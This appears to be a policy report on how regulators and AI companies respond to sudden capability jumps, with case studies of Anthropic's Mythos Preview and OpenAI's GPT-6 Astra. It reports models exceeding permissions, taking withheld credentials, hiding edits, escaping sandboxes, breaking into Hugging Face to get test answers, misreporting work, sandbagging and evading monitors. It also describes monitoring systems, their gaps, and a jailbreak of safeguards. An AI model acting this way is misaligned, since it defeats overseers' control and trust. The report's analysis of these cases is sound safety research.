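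Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten for a death. A jump in ability is not an incident under the Code. But signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on each powerful model they release, and promise to update it if the model's abilities change materially, for example because it has gained better tools. A company that discovered a jump in a model already on sale might therefore have to tell the AI Office but not the California government.

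The EU has stronger powers than the US states. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers mainly cover models on the EU market, so the Commission would find them hard to use against a model available only to a US company's staff.

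### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

No US federal law requires AI companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to share powerful models with the government before release. Developers should consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability that would determine which models the scheme covered, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive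 order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026).

Ten days later, the government used a different power to restrict a model that was already on sale. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including filters that blocked potentially harmful hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

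Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

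The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. US law also applies them to foreigners inside the country, who included some of Anthropic's employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

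The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials considered it a national security threat because of Mythos's hacking ability, and told Axios that rival models were not as dangerous. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness", saying it had dismissed the problem as isolated when it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

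Anthropic's technical case is the better supported of the two. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same code that Amazon's researchers had obtained to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but others with access to the models could repeat the tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. The government has not published a technical case.

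The government's complaint about Anthropic's attitude is harder to dismiss. After the order, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. This took less than three weeks, which suggests that Anthropic could have offered a fix earlier, though not within 90 minutes.

Politics may also have played a part in the June order. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI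 models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing the earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both versions, and Fable was available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments in exchange. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common standard for the industry.

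Anthropic's promise of earlier access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Unlike the state laws, it depends directly on what a model can do, so it is the closest thing in the US to a duty to report a jump in capability. But it is one company's commitment, and it requires access only before a broad release, so it would not clearly require Anthropic to tell anyone about a model it used only to speed up its own research.

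The episode gave the government influence over other companies without a new law. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

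A similar order could also interfere with internal use. If the government applied export controls to an unreleased model, the company would have to cut off its foreign researchers the same day. American staff could keep training it, so the order would slow the work but not stop it. Leaders who wanted to avoid such an order might draw opposite lessons from June. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told officials about the planned release several times and nobody had objected, so notice alone did not protect it. Some leaders might give officials much more time with the model, while others might talk less about its dangers.

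### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 six executives signed a one-page agreement with Trump at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

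The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team at each company checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor assesses it independently. A committee of independent directors receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

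The Accord covers models in training, so it would apply to a sudden jump in capability long before a release. But the reports go to directors and auditors, and the companies did not promise to send them to the government. The Accord's examples of what to monitor include hacking and biological and chemical threats, but not automated AI research. At Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the committee would oversee a founder who can replace its members.

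The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

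CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six companies set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, four weeks later, each company is to announce how it will put its internal controls in place, and to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, though there are no agreed standards for the auditor's work. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

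The government also makes requests outside the Accord. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography after their models found weaknesses in it. The two companies restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

### The first 30 days after a jump

Suppose a Californian company with $5 billion in yearly revenue finds a sudden jump in AI capabilities on Monday 1 February 2027, the day after the last Accord deadline. The company has signed the Accord and the EU's Code of Practice. Its new model used more than 10^26 computing operations, and at the end of each quarter the company sends California a summary of the risks of using its models internally.

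| Day | What happens | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests show that the unreleased model can do most of the research staff's work | No incident report. The company notified the European Commission of the model's size before training began |
| 1 | Executives tell the board committee and the auditor | The Accord calls for such reports, but no penalty follows if executives delay |
| 3 | Staff begin using the model widely | The company must first do whatever its framework requires for extensive internal use. It need not publish anything |
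| 5 | Leaders relax a rule in the framework | A 30-day clock starts, and the company must publish the change and its reasons by day 35 |
| 7 | An outside laboratory starts testing the model | No public report, because testing is not deployment |
| 10 | The company finds that the model hid its actions from monitoring during ordinary work, and concludes that this materially raises the risk of catastrophe | The incident clocks start in all three states |
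| 13 | | Reports are due in New York and Illinois |
| 25 | | The report is due in California |
| 30 | The company releases the model | It must publish its risk report by now and give the EU's AI Office a report too |

The next summary of internal-use risks is due in California on 31 March, day 58. If the model had not deceived anyone and had stayed in-house, the company could have spent the whole month using it to build a successor without having to tell any US authority about the jump. The June executive order let the company choose whether to offer the federal government early access. It could have offered 30 days of access from day 0 and still released the model on day 30.

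The deadlines on days 13 and 25 also depend on how quickly the company decides that an incident has occurred. If lawyers took until day 20 to conclude that the hidden actions qualified as an incident, New York's deadline would move to day 23. California's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, and the company might argue that on day 10 it had discovered only puzzling logs. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death, California and Illinois would each allow only 24 hours.

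### What leaders may keep secret

During those 30 days, leaders could lawfully keep the test results, the model's existence and the size of any research speed-up from the American public. When they had to publish something, SB 53 would let them remove trade secrets and details that might endanger security. They would have to describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as they could without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. A listed company can generally stay silent about the breakthrough until a filing is due, though its insiders cannot trade on the news in the meantime.

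SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the speaker made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive could decline to discuss an unreleased model, but would take a legal risk by assuring the public that the company had seen no new dangers.

Company leaders also could not stop certain employees from talking to the authorities. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The company cannot retaliate, and must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with reports going to its officers and directors at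 least quarterly. A safety researcher who thought the jump was that dangerous could call the attorney general on day 1, long before the company had to report anything. Other engineers have only the protection of California's general whistleblower law, and the new protections do not cover anyone who goes to a journalist.

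## What did Anthropic do when Mythos Preview outran its trend?

Anthropic's first weeks with Mythos Preview are the closest real case to that imagined month. Early signs during training suggested the model would be much stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. Leaders let staff use it after a one-day review but did not release a version to the public until 15 weeks later. Most of the record comes from two Anthropic documents, the model's system card and a separate report on its risks.

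### The 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. Staff could then connect it to coding tools that act on company systems with little supervision. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time kept a model away from those tools for 24 hours. It worried that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might act against the company from inside its systems.

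Only a small group could use the model that day. Specialists in security, alignment and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, looked for signs that the model was deliberately failing tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

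The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders approved this, and on 24 February staff began using an early version widely.

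The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later concluded that the short window had led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that they had not tested the model enough on long tasks. Rare failures show up only across many sessions and many kinds of work. The small test group limited the danger that day, but it also meant reviewers saw much less variety than staff soon would.

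### What internal use revealed

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of Mythos Preview. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It publicly posted a staff member's technical material against that person's wishes. Several times it searched a computer's memory and obtained access credentials that Anthropic had withheld. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, it tried to hide what it had done. In one of these cases, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history.

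In the best-known incident, researchers put an early version of Mythos Preview on an isolated computer and told it to break out and send a message to the person running the test. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, that person was the safety researcher Sam Bowman, who was in a park when the model's email arrived. The model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which the researchers had not asked it to do. It did not reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

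Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. After those versions misbehaved, it changed the model's training several times, and it says it has not seen the final version misbehave as severely. By its own measures, Mythos Preview was both the best-aligned model it had released and the one with the greatest risk from misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this one of the most important admissions in the system card. The risk is greater because a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, and people supervise it less because it usually does well. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

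Anthropic also found mistakes in its own processes. One could have affected how its models use their written reasoning, which people read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to write something harmless and behave badly anyway. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned current models are. Anthropic did not think its errors posed significant safety risks in Mythos Preview, but accepted that more capable models would require more rigour.

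### The size of the jump

The first warnings about hacking came from Anthropic's own staff. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, studies how criminals and spies could abuse the company's models. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* relays Bloomberg's account that he tried Mythos in February and was staggered by its abilities. Carlini said he found more bugs in a couple of weeks with Mythos than ever before, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the company's experts warned that the model could hack the systems that underlie most modern computing.

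Tests show a clear improvement over Opus 4.6 almost everywhere, but its size varies a great deal.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Gaining at least partial control of a Firefox component | 15.2% | 84% |
| Making the training of a language model run faster | 34-fold | 52-fold |
| Error on a forecasting task (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 |
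| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best score | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Writing a compiler, share of complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% |

The most quoted comparison is more dramatic. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, about 90 times as many as the two Opus 4.6 had managed. These figures don't seem comparable, because the 181 appear to come from a formal test of 250 attempts and the two from earlier work. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of attempts, which is 181 out of 250. Counting partial control as well, it succeeded about 5.5 times as often as Opus 4.6.

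Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in hacking because an attack consists of many steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps and all of them must succeed. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 98% raises the share of attacks it completes from about 11% (0.8^10) to about 82% (0.98^10). Developers who watched only the individual steps would see a moderate improvement and might not expect the jump in completed attacks.

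The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still outperformed earlier models when Anthropic removed them. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak defences, though. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of an isolated computer with up-to-date protection.

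On the company's combined index the model also broke above the trend, and Mowshowitz later described the jump as several release cycles big.

### Whether the model could do Anthropic's research

The model's hacking ability drove the decision about release, but whether it could do the work of Anthropic's researchers matters more for AGI. Anthropic concluded, mainly from staff impressions, that it could not. Respondents to the staff survey mentioned that the model had trouble managing vague, week-long tasks, checking its own work and following instructions.

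Some staff had thought otherwise at first, and in the early weeks several claimed that the model had independently produced a major research result. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan, and in others the full timeline left it unclear who had contributed what. Anthropic notes that it concentrated on claims of success, which are the most likely to turn out smaller when checked. This evidence would not include helpful work that nobody noticed.

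Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, because its tests were saturated. Late in the evaluation, it had also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. The company attributed the jump to human research but gave further details only to selected reviewers, so outsiders could check little of the reasoning.

That attribution settled the question under one half of the threshold, which counts faster progress only if AI is a substantial cause. A company that came close to AGI through a human insight would therefore not cross that half, however large the jump. It would have to notice that the model met the other half, the ability to replace its whole research staff, and the main evidence for that is staff opinion.

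Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but outside estimates are lower. An online post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, cites an estimate by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model sped up Anthropic's research as much as if its staff worked 1.55 times as fast. Either gain would be valuable to a company competing over a lead of a few months.

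### The decision to restrict the model

The public first learned of the model in March, when a data leak revealed its existence and its internal codename, Capybara, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic’s madcap March*. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered $100 million in credits for using its models. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists the eleven main partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic later extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations.

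Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use for abuse but did not block anything, because defenders often need to write an attack to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

AI Productivity relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users got hold of the model despite Anthropic's access restrictions. Their methods and what they did with the model are not public.

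The nearest precedent was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI partly withheld in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. Jack Clark, who handled the policy side of that decision, later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI had relied on a prediction about misuse, but Anthropic could point to specific software flaws and let the software's owners check them.

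In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. It used the framework to assess Mythos Preview for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and dealt with hacking separately. Leaders therefore chose to restrict the model. That is some evidence that a company can show restraint without a rule, but its leaders could also decide to lift the restriction.

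### Two events on 24 February

Version 3.0 of the framework, which dropped the old promise to pause, took effect on the day staff began using the model. No public evidence connects the two events, and the timing may be a coincidence. The reasons given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) do not include a new model.

The leaders who approved the new version probably knew that a much stronger model was about to reach staff, since the signs had appeared during training. That does not show that they changed the policy because of it. By Anthropic's assessment, the old promise might not have applied anyway, because the model had not crossed the research threshold and its protections against weapons misuse were at least as strong as before. But the people who made that assessment had already dropped the promise. In February, before the model was public, Mowshowitz praised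 Anthropic for dropping the promise openly, which he thought much better than quietly changing the policy right before a release.

Anthropic's first Risk Report came out with version 3.0, and the strongest model it discussed was Opus 4.6. An online critique, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that an analysis of Mythos Preview was due before 7 April. A few outside customers had early access, and if that counted as public deployment, the framework required an analysis immediately. The critic is less sure about a separate 30-day deadline for models in internal use. Staff had been using the model for 42 days when Anthropic published its analysis, but the company could argue that the 30 days began later.

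### Restraint, marketing or advantage

The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). In October, Amodei defended it as a sacrifice for safety in a reply to a critic on X. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He also estimated that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

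Part of that delay was ordinary preparation. Fifteen weeks passed between the start of internal use and the public release on 9 June, but Anthropic was still testing and retraining the model for the first six. If it could otherwise have launched on 7 April, it gave up about nine weeks of sales to the general public by restricting access, which is still a large sacrifice for a company with a lead of a few months.

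Sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings about the model as a sales campaign. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that the company's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous, and that two months later it was selling a version with some guardrails. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with people who see the company's warnings as scaremongering for marketing. That year Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

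This reading is hard to rule out from the evidence Anthropic published in April. Schneier on Security compares that evidence to a highlight reel, because Anthropic did not say how often the model flagged safe code as vulnerable. It reported only that security contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found experts who took the abilities seriously but doubted the most alarming claims.

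Still, a desire for publicity does not fully explain what Anthropic did. Outside testers confirmed much of the improvement, and a company that only wanted attention could have announced the danger and released a filtered version the same week. The restriction may have been both sincere and good for business, and neither the valuation nor the lost sales can show which motive mattered more.

Glasswing partners could also repair their own systems months before smaller businesses could use anything similar. Amazon, whose cloud division was a partner, is a major investor in Anthropic. But many partners, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, maintain software that billions of people use, so their fixes benefit outsiders too.

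Anthropic's own advantage was harder to share. Its staff used the model throughout the period for coding, research and generating training data, while rivals could not buy it for those purposes. The online post on Fable 5 claims that Anthropic deliberately weakened that model's machine-learning abilities so that competitors could not use it to speed up their research, and later switched to less controversial methods. If so, the company understood the value of an exclusive research tool. Withholding a model from the public protects people from misuse, but it also preserves any lead the model gives its owner.

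### What changed by June

Anthropic put Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, on general sale on 9 June. It had said in April that general models with strong hacking skills would refuse plainly malicious work, such as writing computer worms, and most other high-risk work, such as turning software flaws into attacks. By June it had built filters to block such work, and its partners had had nine weeks to fix the flaws they knew about.

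This answers part of Marcus's complaint, since a model that is unsafe to sell without filters can be safe to sell with good ones. But that depends on the filters working, and Amazon's researchers found a way round them within two days. Delay also helps only for a limited time. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's staff had first used Mythos Preview about eight months earlier.

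### How far the case carries over to AGI

Mythos Preview was not AGI, and most of what made Anthropic's decision manageable would be missing if a model could do nearly all intellectual work. Anthropic knew what harm it feared, could demonstrate it on real software, and had partners who wanted to help fix the problem. If a model could replace researchers, leaders would have no flaw to patch and no outside defenders to call on, and the main danger would come from their own use of the model.

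Anthropic was much less cautious about internal use. It paused for one day, and when staff found early versions concealing their actions, it continued, relying on monitoring and further training to correct them. There is no public sign that it paused training because of the jump. This approach may have been reasonable for a model whose mistakes any experienced colleague would catch, but it would be far riskier with a system whose mistakes and deceptions staff could not recognise.

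Anthropic has since lengthened the wait. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment can start immediately. The same article objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that nobody outside the company can check whether it waits.

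## What did OpenAI do when Astra crossed its highest threshold?

Anthropic's framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview over the model's hacking skill, so its leaders relied on their own judgement. OpenAI, by contrast, had a rule that if a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the threshold, and OpenAI released it 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached it.

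OpenAI also stopped other work between July and October 2026. News reports sometimes ran these stoppages together, but they differed in scope and cause.

| What OpenAI held back | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in at Hugging Face | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with many jobs still paused on 18 August | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
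| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To set higher standards for the run and gather evidence of alignment |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model got round its internet restrictions |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work |

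### The July break-in and the August finding

In July, two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a hacking test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. Astra was not involved. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

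OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on any research job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The exact dates are unclear. Condon (2026) places the pause in July, while Fortune (2026) places it in August.

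On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on tests and expert opinion, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

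The measures of 7 August are better evidence of how leaders respond to a jump in ability than the two-week pause is, because Astra had not harmed anyone. But OpenAI had just seen from the break-in what could happen when containment failed, and leaders without that experience might have waited for firmer test results.

### What OpenAI says it cost

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum. A spokesperson told Forlini that the company had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks". Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the research jobs it considered riskiest and left some jobs that used tools unmonitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors any use of tools.

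The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a great deal between jobs.

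Monitoring a job that uses 1,000 chips to run a model would take about 200 more chips. A company with no spare chips would have to cut such jobs by about a sixth to make room (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%). The loss across the whole company would be smaller, because the estimate covers only running models, not adjusting their weights.

If OpenAI's monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI also expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore do not have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a job. This is similar to the emergency halt that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government project, but it starts with an automated alert rather than an employee's suspicion.

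The limit gives an AI agent a long time to act. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so at worst an agent might continue for about an hour before anyone stopped it. By November OpenAI had built a system called Control Room that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so the slowest step is now deciding whether to give the order.

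OpenAI did not set a date for the paused work to restart. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with a job until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, approved, arguing that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and that a fixed delay was not the point, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This approach avoids the weakness of Anthropic's 14-day wait, which ends on schedule whatever the company has learned, but it leaves OpenAI to decide when it has met the standard.

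Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. He thought the whole field would have to agree on standards but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to a statement reproduced in the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the two-week pause covered only some of the company's training.

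Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By 2 September it had taken a similar step after an incident in a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI was still able to release one of the strongest models available in September despite its pause, which is some evidence against Anthropic's fear that a company pausing alone would fall behind. That evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI's pause lasted only a few weeks and Anthropic was worried about a much longer one.

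### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI specified safeguards and kept working on its models. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued through August under stricter controls, and some work on Astra met the new requirements immediately. OpenAI acknowledged that its pause after the break-in "did not halt all research".

Whether this broke the framework depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI requires a halt for models that have reached Critical, but only extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach it. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI's position was that Astra might have reached Critical. On 1 September it announced that Astra had met the threshold and, in the same post, that its safeguards were good enough for release. As far as the public can tell, the requirement to halt was therefore never in force. The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions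 of Astra, had restarted four days before the announcement.

This sequence is defensible because OpenAI took precautions while it was still unsure, which is better than waiting for a finding and then stopping everything. The evidence also grew in those 25 days. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

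But a company could use the same sequence to avoid ever having to halt. It could leave the formal finding open until its safeguards were ready, then announce both together. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the finding for this purpose, but the framework sets no deadline for moving from "cannot rule out" to a decision.

OpenAI has also described its measures but has not published a Critical standard that outsiders could compare them with. On 29 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale, it set out some of its practices in guidelines that recommend tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and a system that automatically pauses a run after a serious alert. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out internal use and release.

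### The safeguards OpenAI judged sufficient

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra acting without permission. It trained the model to refuse more requests, limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers that included the US government, and added monitors that can stop a task automatically. In a test using requests designed to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still succeeded against the model itself, although OpenAI also has filters outside the model.

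The evidence on unauthorised action looks stronger at first. OpenAI built a test modelled on the July break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

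These results are harder to interpret because Astra is also better at hiding what it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, says that the model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes succeeded at sabotage. If the monitors rely partly on written reasoning, better concealment may explain some of the fall in flags. OpenAI says that Astra evaded monitoring mainly when instructed to, and that it respects security limits better overall. The company also accepts that it needs ways to check a model's alignment that do not depend on reading its reasoning.

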